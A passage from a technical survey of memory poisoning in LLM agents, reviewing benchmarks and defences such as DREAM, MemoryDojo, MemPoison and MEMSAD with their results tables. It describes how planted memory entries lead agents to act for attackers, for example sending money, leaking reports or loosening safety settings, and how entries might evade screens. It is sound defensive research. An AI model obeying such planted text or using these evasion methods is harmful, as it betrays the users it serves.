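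Xiong and colleagues compared the full system with weaker versions on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps, using a Gemma model. A task counted as a success if enough agents answered correctly. Damage is the share of final answers, among agents the attacker did not control, that were wrong after a planted entry had been retrieved.

| Version | Successful tasks | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.4% | 0.1% |
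| Gate at retrieval only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
| All gates, usefulness never updated | 68.1% | 17.4% |
| All gates, no feedback on correct answers | 67.7% | 16.3% |

Filtering only at retrieval was much weaker, even with the same risk score and feedback. Tracking usefulness mattered almost as much as the other gates. But the feedback came from the benchmark's correct answers, so it was unusually reliable. The last row is probably a better guide to how an agent would perform without such feedback.

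The results also varied between attacks. InjectAgent is a benchmark of attacks through tool output. On it, the same Gemma model completed 33.3% of tasks with MAPLE-Guard and 60.5% with PIGuard, a filter that detects injected instructions. MAPLE-Guard's risk score relies on fixed phrases and source markers, so an attacker who avoids the phrases and uses an ordinary channel may get past it.

### Forgetting suspicious entries

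*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang et al., 2026) describes DREAM, a system that multiplies an entry's similarity by a weight between 0 and 1 instead of adding points for trust. An entry with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.01 scores 0.009, so almost any genuine entry outranks it. DREAM lowers the weights of suspicious entries over repeated checks until those entries have almost no influence, without deleting them or training a model.

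Each check adds a little random noise to every embedding and measures how well the entry withstands it. An entry becomes suspicious if its result is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average. The weight *w* of an entry that fails this test, or that hasn't proved useful enough, then shrinks:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w\,e^{-\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\lambda_0(1+ks)(1-c)$$

Here *s* is how suspicious the entry is and *c* is how useful it has been in successful tasks, both from 0 to 1. For the hospital agent, λ₀ was 0.4 and *k* was 10, so a fully suspicious entry with no record of usefulness has λ = 4.4 and keeps 1.2% of its weight after one update. Entries that pass the test and have *c* above 0.5 regain weight.

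Liu and colleagues tested DREAM against AgentPoison and MINJA on a hospital agent and an agent that answers general-knowledge questions from StrategyQA. Each cell gives the attack's success rate without DREAM, then with it.

| Attack and dataset | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU | 100% → 2.1% | 62.5% → 3.7% |
| AgentPoison, StrategyQA | 60.0% → 0% | 80.0% → 3.5% |
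| MINJA, eICU | 90.7% → 1.6% | 62.5% → 0% |
| MINJA, MIMIC-III | 63.4% → 0% | 66.7% → 0% |
| MINJA, StrategyQA | 90.8% → 12.0% | 45.6% → 2.8% |

Accuracy on harmless questions rose as well. In the AgentPoison test on eICU with GPT-5.4-mini, it went from 70.8% to 85.0%.

These are the strongest results of any ranking defence described here, but the noise test doesn't fully explain them. The test adds up three measures. The first is the similarity between an embedding and a noisy copy of it. Because the noise is equally likely in every direction, this similarity depends on the embedding's length and not on what the text means. The third measure is calculated entirely from the first. Only the second uses the rest of the store, and it gives higher, less suspicious scores to entries far from the store's average. AgentPoison puts its entries in an empty region of the embedding space, so they should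 tend to score as less suspicious on this measure. The defence might work because the embeddings of planted texts differ in length, or much of its effect might come from the record of successful tasks.

DREAM's settings could also penalise genuine entries. If the check results follow a bell curve, about 21% of entries fall below the cutoff in every check, whether or not any are planted. Genuine entries then need a record of usefulness to recover, but DREAM divides the credit for a successful task among all the entries the agent retrieved. If four contributed equally, each earns only 0.25, which is below the 0.5 needed to regain weight. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that genuine entries kept almost all their weight, perhaps because they start with a good record or because one entry usually gets most of the credit.

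The two agents needed different settings, and the general-knowledge agent was especially sensitive to them. Raising *k* from 15 to 25 cut its accuracy from 61.2% to 32.4%. An operator would have to find suitable settings without knowing which entries were planted.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the noise test could design entries to pass it, though they consider this difficult with the limited access most attackers have. In these experiments, a successful attack usually made the agent's answer wrong, which would have damaged the planted entry's record. But an attacker might not need to know the test if the planted entry leaves the visible task intact. The invoice note, for example, would earn credit every time a client received an invoice.

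## How planted entries change behaviour over many sessions

A language model's parameters stay the same from one session to the next. If an agent handles invoices differently in June than it did in May, and nobody has replaced the model or its instructions, the cause must be text in its context or files left by earlier sessions. A planted entry can therefore cause behavioural drift, a lasting change in the agent's actions, only if the agent keeps retrieving it or if it leads the agent to save something else that later sessions keep using.

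### Why agents act on what they retrieve

Many agents treat old tasks as examples to copy. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, 2025) measured this in three agents: one that answered questions about hospital records, one that planned a car's path and one that classified network attacks. The more closely a new request matched the request in a retrieved record, the more closely the agent's output matched the output in that record. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, but the pattern also held with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

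Copying past records helps an agent only if the records are correct. When the hospital agent stored everything it did over about 2,400 tasks, it got 13.0% of answers right, compared with 16.9% when it used a fixed set of 100 correct examples. When it stored only answers that matched the correct ones, it got 38.9% right. These tests involved no attacker; the agent copied its own mistakes, stored the copies and then copied those. Srivastava and He expect MemoryGraft's harmful records to change behaviour through the same imitation, but they measured only retrieval.

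An agent can also mistake a planted entry for something the user wants. In MemoryDojo, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, an agent using the memory system A-MEM obeyed the optimised attack text in 19% of the sessions where it first read the text in a tool's output. When it retrieved the text from memory in later tasks, it obeyed 47% of the time. With Letta, the figures were 26% and 64%. The agents may have trusted their own notes more than a tool's output, but the researchers also selected these texts for their effect on later tasks, which would widen the gap.

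Repetition may add to this. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries carrying the same instruction make it look like an established requirement or precedent. An agent that finds a note about invoice copies and records of three invoices it sent with copies has more reason to send a copy with the next invoice. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately from the other two.

### One planted text in MemoryDojo

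MemoryDojo (November 2026) follows a single attack text through a sequence of sessions, which Yang and colleagues call a trajectory. They built the trajectories from existing agent tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging app Slack. In most runs, the attacker adds one text to one tool result in the first session and then does nothing more. The attacker's goal depends on the domain, such as getting the agent to send a particular email, transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel.

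The benchmark has 155 trajectories. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from one domain, and each trajectory has 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix tasks from the four domains and have up to 60 sessions. The last 31 repeat the mixed tasks with about 50 earlier conversations already in the memory store. The main tests used GPT-5.6 Luna both as the agent and as the model inside each memory system.

The table covers the single-domain trajectories, which started with an empty store. Each cell shows the figure for the unoptimised text, then the figure for the optimised text.

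| Memory system | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Action rate | Later-task effect rate | Trajectories affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% → 97.9% | 89.8% → 93.4% | 23.4% → 47.1% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% → 100% | 33.4% → 30.6% | 23.2% → 30.4% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% → 95.7% | 64.9% → 72.2% | 23.6% → 64.1% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
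| Mem0 | 60.8% → 77.4% | 56.7% → 71.7% | 13.9% → 29.3% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% → 98.9% | 86.2% → 92.8% | 23.7% → 32.1% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

As in the earlier Mem0 example, multiplying the retrieval rate by the action rate gives the share of later tasks affected. For the unoptimised text on A-MEM, this is 0.8984 × 0.2339 = 0.2101, or 21%.

Four of the five systems stored nearly every attack text, so the differences between them arose after storage. A-MEM and Memora can give the agent the original text of a session, which includes the attack. Graphiti also stores the session, but its search returns only short facts about how things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the attack word for word, but the facts it returned did not include it.

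Optimising the planted text worked mainly by making agents more likely to follow it. On A-MEM, the action rate doubled while the retrieval rate barely changed, and on Letta the action rate nearly tripled. On Mem0, the optimised text also survived fact extraction more often.

The effects also clustered, with some trajectories affected repeatedly and others not at all. If the unoptimised text on A-MEM had affected each later task independently with a probability of 21%, about 75% of trajectories of these lengths would have had at least one affected task, but only 45.7% did.

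Dividing the later-task effect rate by the share of affected trajectories roughly estimates the proportion of later tasks the attack affected within those trajectories. With the optimised text, this is highest on Letta, at about 92%, compared with 62% on A-MEM and 31% on Graphiti. Letta keeps some memory blocks permanently visible, so an attack text that gets into one can influence every task, while one that doesn't may have no effect.

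The same optimised texts had these later-task effect rates on Luna and the three other models:

| Memory system | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 24.0% | 28.9% | 33.9% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 4.9% | 35.3% | 15.1% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 2.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 48.7% | 38.8% | 31.7% |

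GPT-5.4-mini obeyed the attack 48% to 72% of the time in the session where it first read it, far more often than the other models did. But on three of the memory systems, it did what the attacker wanted in fewer than 5% of later tasks. Testing only the first session could therefore give the wrong ranking of how vulnerable models are in agents with memory.

### Persistence and propagation

A planted entry can reach a later session through persistence, where the search returns the original entry, or through propagation, where it returns another entry that now carries the attacker's meaning. That other entry may be one the agent wrote after acting on the original, or an older note that the memory system merged the original into. The note about invoice copies persists when the search returns it in April, and it propagates when the agent sends a copy in March and records having done so.

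To tell the two apart, Yang and colleagues compared the store before and after the attack session. They counted an entry carrying the attack as an original if that session had created or changed it, and as a case of propagation otherwise. They then checked which kind was present in each later session that retrieved planted content. The cells again give the result for the unoptimised text, then for the optimised text.

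| Memory system | Only the original | Original and newer entries | Only newer entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60.3% → 37.2% | 31.7% → 49.6% | 8.0% → 13.3% |
| Graphiti | 81.9% → 62.7% | 12.7% → 19.8% | 5.5% → 17.5% |
| Letta | 77.3% → 46.5% | 21.0% → 52.9% | 1.7% → 0.6% |
| Mem0 | 78.1% → 53.9% | 21.0% → 41.7% | 0.9% → 4.3% |
| Memora | 62.4% → 47.7% | 31.1% → 39.8% | 6.6% → 12.5% |

With the optimised text on A-MEM, about 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted content received at least one entry newer than the original planted one. Deleting the original just before those sessions would have left the attack in the agent's context.

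These figures may be too low for some real agents. MemoryDojo removes retrieved notes from the record of a session before the memory system processes it, so an entry spreads only if the agent mentions it or acts on it, or if the memory system merges it into another note. An agent that saves its whole context, including retrieved notes, would spread a planted entry even in sessions where it ignored the entry's instruction.

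An agent can also move a planted statement from short-term to long-term memory without the attacker telling it to. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports that routine saving moved content from social posts into long-term memory, where it affected the agent's behaviour in a new session.

### How the effect fades

In the mixed-domain trajectories, the later-task effect rate for A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora fell as more sessions passed after the attack. Retrieval mostly fell too, as expected when each new session adds genuine entries that compete with the planted ones. Letta's effect rate, however, stayed at about 15% from the first ten sessions to beyond the thirtieth, and its retrieval rate stayed above 50%, because its permanent blocks don't have to compete in a search. The evidence for long distances is limited, since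 only six of the 31 trajectories have more than 31 sessions.

The attack was less effective on four of five systems when the store already had something in it. Yang and colleagues moved the optimised text from the first session to the middle of each single-domain trajectory. The later-task effect rate fell from 46.3% to 6.7% on Letta, from 44.0% to 31.9% on A-MEM, from 29.8% to 23.4% on Memora and from 9.3% to 4.5% on Graphiti. On Mem0 it rose from 21.0% to 25.0%.

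Planted entries also had much less effect on tasks outside the domain the attacker targeted. In each cell below, the first figure is for tasks in the target domain and the second is for tasks in the other three domains.

| Memory system | Retrieval rate | Action rate | Later-task effect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 82.0% / 66.0% | 27.3% / 5.4% | 22.3% / 3.5% |
| Graphiti | 30.1% / 7.6% | 36.4% / 0% | 10.9% / 0% |
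| Letta | 57.8% / 55.0% | 65.9% / 11.6% | 38.1% / 6.4% |
| Mem0 | 45.2% / 35.6% | 38.9% / 7.6% | 17.6% / 2.7% |
| Memora | 84.0% / 71.2% | 28.6% / 4.5% | 24.0% / 3.2% |

On every system except Graphiti, the search returned the planted content almost as often for unrelated tasks as for related ones, but the model usually ignored it when the task was unrelated. Pulipaka and colleagues found the same pattern with false memories about users, which models rarely followed in unrelated conversations. Models therefore ignore much of the irrelevant planted content that one might expect ranking to filter out, although a 6% chance of an unwanted payment during an unrelated task is still serious.

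### Fifty earlier conversations

For the last 31 trajectories, Yang and colleagues loaded the store with 38 to 62 harmless conversations, about 500 messages in all, before running the mixed tasks with the attack in the first task. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the same tasks without these earlier conversations, then with them.

| Memory system | Retrieval rate | Later-task effect rate | Trajectories affected at least once |
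|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

Write rates hardly changed, so the protection came from later steps. On A-MEM and Memora, retrieval fell by about 30 points while the action rate stayed roughly the same, which suggests that the planted entries had to compete with others in the search. Letta went from being the most affected system to the only unaffected one. It still stored the attack text 96% of the time, but probably in its searchable archive instead of the permanent blocks, which the earlier conversations had already filled. An agent built like Letta may be most vulnerable in its first few sessions.

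Memora reports that the attack affected 5.3% of later tasks but 45% of trajectories, where a trajectory counts as affected if at least one of its later tasks is. The trajectories average about 21 later tasks, so a rate of 5.3% comes to about 1.1 affected tasks per trajectory. Yang and colleagues ran each trajectory once for each of the four domains' attack aims, making 124 runs. The percentages correspond to 138 affected tasks in 56 runs, an average of about 2.5 per affected run. The 45% is more relevant to an attacker who needs one transfer to go through, while the 5.3% is more useful for estimating how often the agent will misbehave on a given day.

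The attack also made agents using A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 less accurate when they were asked about the earlier conversations after the last task, even though the question had nothing to do with the attack. The agents still completed nearly as many of their ordinary tasks.

These conversations were also general chats. An office agent's records of sent emails and paid invoices would probably outrank the planted entry more often than these chats did.

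### Drift without an attacker

Memories can distort an agent's actions even when no attacker planted them. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless memories about a user's private life, then an unrelated professional task. In one scenario, the memories describe someone who likes to do things quickly and even skims novels. When the agent then has to merge a large product catalogue, it sets the tool's validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

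Their benchmark has 105 such scenarios, covering five traits (impatience, thrift, minimalism, tolerance of risk and self-reliance) and seven professional fields. Each scenario lists the tool settings that matter. The researchers compared the agent's choices with no memories, neutral memories and biased memories that expressed the trait. The degradation rate is the share of listed settings that became worse than with no memories. Across eight models, it was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest biased rate and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the highest.

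The effect persisted when a memory system selected what to store. In tests with Mem0 and two other systems, GPT-5.4's biased rate was between 0.35 and 0.41, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's between 0.71 and 0.73. The systems often dropped the personal context. For example, they stored a remark about eating quickly as a general preference for speed.

These rates describe a worst case because a language model rewrote each scenario up to four times to maximise GPT-5.2's drift. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove the shared words, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift, but GPT-5.4 kept only 41%. The rate at which ordinary users' memories have this effect is unknown.

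To see what happens inside a model, Dabas and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B just before it chose a setting and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally at that point. They did this once with a prompt telling it outright to act on the trait and once with a prompt telling it to do the opposite. The difference between the average activations gives a direction, **v**:

$$\mathbf{v}=\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{trait}}-\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{opposite}}$$

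They then removed both prompts, added memories and measured how far the activations moved along that direction:

$$\pi=\frac{(\mathbf{a}_{\text{memories}}-\mathbf{a}_{\text{no memories}})\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Biased memories gave a clearly larger π than neutral ones for all five traits. A story about the user's eating habits moved the model the same way as an order to hurry. The researchers also pushed the activations back along **v** in 66 cases where the memories had caused a wrong setting, and this restored the correct value in 49 cases. This is stronger evidence than the measurement alone because it shows that the direction helps determine the choice.

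Biased memories also drew the model's attention away from the user's request and the tool's description. Memories that shared words with a setting drew the most attention. Replacing those words with synonyms reduced the drift from 0.33 to 0.24, so shared wording explains only part of it. These results come from one open-weight model, and others may work differently.

An attacker could exploit this by planting a plausible remark about the user's character, which might be enough to loosen a safety setting. The results also mean that tests of some attacks need a control group with ordinary memories. The attack goals in MemoryDojo are so specific that an agent would almost never carry them out by chance, but if an attack aimed to make the agent less careful, harmless notes could cause some of the measured effect.

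Ordinary conversation can also change the memory entries about how the agent should behave. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, ran attack-free 24-turn chats on OpenClaw and scored the changes to its memory files. A higher score means the files gave the agent more freedom to act without permission, use powerful tools or skip checks. With GPT-5.4, the routine chats scored 5.5, and the same chats with one injected message scored between 5.0 and 6.0, depending on how the message arrived. Across four models, adding the injection raised the average score in only 10 of 16 comparisons.

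Xu and colleagues measured only the files and reset them after each run, so the scores don't measure what the agent would have done next. Their scoring also flagged many changes that human judges considered minor. In chats based on real users' conversations, the scores were lower but not zero.

### Does drift accumulate?

An agent's behaviour could drift only when the search returns a planted entry, or the drift could accumulate, becoming stronger or more frequent as the agent works. Lam and colleagues expect accumulation, but their argument is conceptual and they didn't measure it.

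In MemoryDojo, each instance of the behaviour seems to need a fresh retrieval. In every set of results, the later-task effect rate equals the retrieval rate times the action rate, to within rounding. The effect rate would be higher if agents had sometimes carried out the attacker's aim without retrieving a planted entry. This assumes that Yang and colleagues calculated the action rate only over sessions with a retrieval, as its name implies.

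Notes that carry the attacker's aim can still accumulate in the store. Suppose an agent writes one note per session, starts with one planted note and carries out the attacker's aim in a fifth of later sessions. After ten more sessions, about three of its eleven notes would carry the aim, compared with one if nothing propagated. These numbers are close to those for the unoptimised text on A-MEM, which saves each session as a note.

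Whether propagation can sustain the attack depends on how fast genuine notes arrive. On four of the five memory systems, the effect faded over the mixed-domain trajectories, so newer planted entries didn't make up for the growing competition from genuine notes. The optimised texts produced more propagation and higher action rates, but this doesn't show that propagation raised the action rates. When an agent obeys planted entries more often, it also writes more entries recording what it did, so propagation would increase even if those extra entries had no influence on behaviour.

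Studies of agents that were not under attack offer better evidence that errors can reinforce themselves. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent draws a faulty rule from its past tasks, follows it in a new task and then draws the same rule again from the record of that task. The paper compares agents that stored the rules they wrote with agents that used each rule once and discarded it. Both kept the full records of their tasks. The table shows success on new tasks after ten rounds of learning in a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a simulated shop (WebShop).

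| Model and benchmark | Rules stored | Rules discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Storing the rules made both models worse, and the weaker one much worse. The comparison doesn't show whether the loop caused this or whether a bad rule simply does more harm when the agent keeps retrieving it. Wang and colleagues don't claim that errors inevitably grow, but they note that the loop could continue through the task records even when the agent discards its rules. Similarly, if an operator deleted an attacker's rule, the agent could work it out again from the records of tasks the rule had influenced.

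### What remains after a visible change is reversed

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether undoing a visible change restores an agent's behaviour. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini and had a written description of its character that emphasised care and uncertainty. Tallam changed the description to favour quick, decisive answers and let the agent build up memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the agent's answers showed the decisive style in five workplace decisions, such as how to handle a suspicious payment. The last row below shows the result after Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories.

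| Description | Memories | Decisiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Built up after the edit | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Built up after the edit | 5.4 |

The share of the change that remained was

$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68$$

Someone who checked only the description would have thought the agent was back to normal, even though about two thirds of the change remained.

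This is a weak measurement because it used only five tasks, one family of models and one model as judge. The memories also included statements that users liked speed, which would encourage quick answers whatever the earlier description was. An agent with the original description and the same memories would have received the same input even if nobody had ever edited the description, so the 0.68 measures how strongly those memories influence the agent. The edit could have contributed only by affecting which memories the agent stored.

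In a second test, with ten tasks on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, Tallam used no judge and instead compared the embeddings of the answers with those of an agent that had the original description and no memories. By this measure, 78% to 80% of the change remained. But the memories were 50 short technical questions and answers, unrelated to the edit, and could hardly have made the agent decisive. So much of the change may have remained because adding almost any text to the context changes the wording of answers. Tallam acknowledges that the test can't show which explanation is correct.

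Restoring the description and emptying the memory would give the model the same input as before the edit. Its behaviour would then have to return to normal, apart from random variation, as Tallam notes when planning a follow-up. Removing planted entries would do the same, except that their effects can remain in the agent's environment, like the malicious code that Gadgil and colleagues found in a project.

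### More entries over more sessions

No published study seems to have varied the number of planted entries and then followed the agent over many sessions. MemoryDojo follows the agent over many sessions but plants only one text, and Yang and colleagues leave repeated planting to future work. The studies that count planted entries mostly test the agent soon after planting them.

The closest study, by Dabas and colleagues, used harmless preferences and a single request. It kept the number of memories fixed and varied the share that expressed impatience. Gemini 3.1 Pro's degradation rate jumped from 0.07 with no biased memories to 0.88 when a quarter were biased, then stayed level. GPT-5.4's rate rose gradually from 0.07 to 0.31 when all were biased. Extra entries would therefore help an attacker against a model like Gemini mainly by making it more likely that at least one is retrieved, since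 the share in context hardly matters above a quarter. Against a model like GPT-5.4, they would also strengthen the effect each time they are retrieved.

Additional entries would probably help an attacker little at first and more as the memory store fills. When the store started empty, A-MEM and Memora returned planted content for about nine in ten later tasks in the same domain, so a second entry could add little. With fifty earlier conversations in the store and tasks from several domains, they returned it for only about four in ten. An attacker could raise that rate somewhat by planting several entries, each worded for a different kind of task, but the effect would still be limited because agents act on planted content less often outside the target domain.

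## Screening entries before storage and removing them afterwards

The best time to stop a planted entry is before the agent stores it, because no later session has used it yet. Many memory systems therefore screen new entries with fixed rules, a trained classifier or a language model. This works when the planted entry contains something a genuine entry would not, such as a command addressed to the model, but a plain false statement has no such sign. If one is stored, the operator has to find it among the genuine entries, often after it has caused harm.

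### What a screen reacts to

Aegis, the memory system with the trust-weighted ranking, also screens every new entry in up to four stages. It checks length and format, looks for passwords and other secrets, searches for known injection phrases and, optionally, has a language model classify the text. Karunanidhi measured what each stage adds, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the classifier. Direct injections are commands typed into a chat, while indirect ones arrive in content such as a tool's output. The last column covers 339 harmless sentences containing words that tend to trigger injection detectors.

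| Stages switched on | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Secrets detector added | 0% | 62.0% | 0% |
| Injection phrases added | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| Language model added | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

The 83.2% detection rate depends heavily on the secrets detector, which made three quarters of the detections by reacting to text resembling passwords or keys. An attack that doesn't involve credentials would probably get past it. Checking for injection phrases caught no additional indirect attacks. Haiku 4.5 did better when it judged each text without the pipeline, catching 93.2% of indirect injections with the same 3.5% false alarm rate. Two detectors built on an older kind of language model flagged 42.8% of the harmless sentences, so an agent using either one would reject many ordinary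 notes about security.

The same pipeline refused none of the 360 plain false statements. Dash and colleagues also found that existing injection defences don't cover memory poisoning.

### Whether falsehood shows in the text

Karunanidhi argues that a better detector would not have helped, because telling false statements from true ones generally requires information outside the text. The planted claim that the user had 15 playlists, for example, would be true of a user who did have 15. A screen that uses only the text must treat both cases the same way, so it either rejects a true memory or accepts a false one. This argument applies to any private fact, and it is stronger evidence than the result itself, which comes from a single system that was not designed to check facts.

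The argument is weaker for public facts, because a language model may know that a statement about a capital city or a drug dose is wrong. A screen can also compare new entries with stored ones. In Karunanidhi's test, the store already held the genuine exchanges, so this comparison could have exposed the conflict, but it would not have shown which entry was right. The test used the LongMemEval benchmark, where 78 of the 500 questions are about facts that changed during the chats. A screen that rejected every contradiction would lose the newer, correct facts.

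A screen that compared each entry's form with its channel label could have rejected all 360 of these entries without knowing anything about playlists. The labels marked them as content from an untrusted channel, such as a web page, which has little reason to contain a transcript of this user's chats. An attacker could get around this screen by writing entries in a form that suits the channel.

Another option is to tell the screening model which false claim to look for, but the prompt that Dong and colleagues wrote to detect MINJA's patient redirections caught none of the planted entries on the shopping agent. Their general prompt wrongly flagged about two thirds of the genuine hospital records on MIMIC-III, and an agent that refused to store flagged entries would lose those records.

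Screening only MINJA's questions would also miss the final, fully shortened one, which is harmless by itself. A screen would have to check the whole record, including the reasoning the agent wrote.

### Entries that pass one by one

A screen that judges each entry separately can also miss harm that depends on several entries or on a later situation. The benchmark *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026), which is unrelated to the attack of the same name, tests this with 1,227 cases of three kinds:

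- **Direct (353 cases):** One entry contains the whole false claim, for example that a company's production system has moved to an address belonging to the attacker.
- **Split (253 cases):** Several entries each look plausible. One mentions two deployment environments, another calls the new one faster, and a third gives its address, which belongs to the attacker.
- **Conditional (621 cases):** The entry matters only in a certain situation. An example is a rule to send a hidden copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address.

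The researchers tested ten models and three storage formats, with k = 3. The table shows how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Conditional | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Ranking less trusted sources lower | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Checking new entries against old ones | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
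| Language model judging each entry | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Source, consistency and novelty checks combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

Checking new entries against old ones removed 89% of the effect of direct attacks, 56% for split attacks and 64% for conditional ones. Split and conditional attacks are therefore only partly the structural blind spot of screening that Gao and colleagues describe. One likely reason the check still works against them is that at least one entry usually has to contain a specific detail, such as the attacker's address, which the check can compare with what is already stored.

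The check's formula also shows why its success with direct attacks may not extend to plain false statements. It compares each new entry with trusted ones and calculates a risk:

$$r=\min(1,\;0.45\,a+0.35\,s+0.20\,u)$$

Here *a* measures how much wording the two entries share, *s* is 1 if they give conflicting addresses or similar details, and *u* is 1 if the new entry uses a word such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects an entry when its risk *r* exceeds 0.58. The false playlist entry has no address and no such word, so its risk can't exceed 0.45 and the check would always accept it.

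The benchmark provides little evidence of how many genuine updates these defences reject. The runs without an attack contained only background information, which the consistency check admits automatically, so it had no genuine updates to reject. Accuracy in those runs stayed within about two points of the original 94.4% with most defences. The researchers did test genuine updates with a defence that rejects every new entry. Attack success fell to 3.7%, but the agents got only 2.2% of answers right on tasks that depended on a genuine update. For defences with an adjustable threshold, the researchers aimed to keep 85% of genuine entries.

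### How many entries the search returns

Gao and colleagues also varied k with no defence in place. Attacks succeeded more often as k grew, and the rise was steepest for split attacks, starting at around k = 2. Without an attack, accuracy was very low when the search returned nothing and roughly constant from k = 1 upwards.

A split attack needs all its parts in the context at once, so a three-part attack can't succeed at k = 2. At larger k, if each part independently has a 60% chance of being retrieved, all three are retrieved 22% of the time (0.6³). If each chance is 80%, this rises to 51%. This may explain why ranking less trusted sources lower hardly affected direct attacks but cut split ones by two thirds, since keeping out one part can be enough to stop a split attack.

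A small k therefore seems to defend against split attacks with little loss of accuracy on these tasks. Accuracy stayed level, which suggests that most of the tasks needed only one genuine memory. An agent that has to combine several would lose more accuracy.

Adding keyword search to embedding search made the attacks more effective in a test on Mem0 with Qwen3-32B and 500 earlier records. The success rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for direct attacks and from 29.8% to 44.0% for conditional attacks. Accuracy without an attack was also better with embedding search alone.

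### Whether easy retrieval makes an entry detectable

Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, proposes using the attacker's need for retrieval as a warning sign. A planted entry has to lie close to the victim's query in embedding space, so the defence measures how close each new entry is to the queries that users have recently asked. For a new entry *c* and a list *H* of recent queries, it calculates

$$s(c)=\max_{q\in H}\cos\big(E(c),E(q)\big)$$

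where *E* gives the embedding of a text. The system rejects the entry if *s*(*c*) exceeds *μ* + *κσ*. Here *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of the scores in a sample of genuine entries, and *κ* is normally 2.

If the list contains the victim's query and that query is the closest one to the entry, the warning score is the same number that the search uses to rank the entry. An attacker who gradually shifts the entry's embedding to lower the warning score therefore lowers its similarity to the victim's query by the same amount. Gowda proves this and also shows that an attacker can evade a detector that lacks such a link to the ranking score.

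The proof assumes that the query list contains the victim's query, that the embeddings have a fixed length, and that the attacker can change them only gradually. The version that Gowda recommends averages the highest similarity with the mean similarity to all the queries, which weakens the link. Gowda also guarantees detection, but only if the planted entry is closer to the victim's query than every sampled genuine entry by a set margin and the query is not unusual for that list.

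A planted entry can score high enough to be retrieved and still pass the screen, because the search and the screen have different cut-offs. Suppose the screen rejects entries scoring above 0.75 and the fifth-best genuine entry scores 0.60. A planted entry at 0.71 passes the screen, and a search with k = 5 still returns it. The screen can also reject genuine entries for being relevant, since the most useful memories tend to be close to what users ask.

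Dong and colleagues found that the records MINJA plants overlap with genuine ones in embedding space. The agents they attacked rank records by the stored question alone, and MINJA's final question is an ordinary one. A planted record therefore has the same embedding as a genuine record with the same question, and no threshold on the ranking score can separate the two.

Gowda nevertheless reports catching 40% of MINJA's entries, 20% of InjecMEM's and none of AgentPoison's, with no false alarms among 1,000 synthetic entries standing in for genuine ones. Detection of AgentPoison rose to 100% when the query list included queries with the attacker's trigger, which a defender would not normally have. The tests used only 5 to 15 planted entries per attack. The search also returned the simulated MINJA entries for only 14% of the victim's queries, which suggests that the simulation was weaker than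 the original attack, so the 40% is poor evidence against the overlap.

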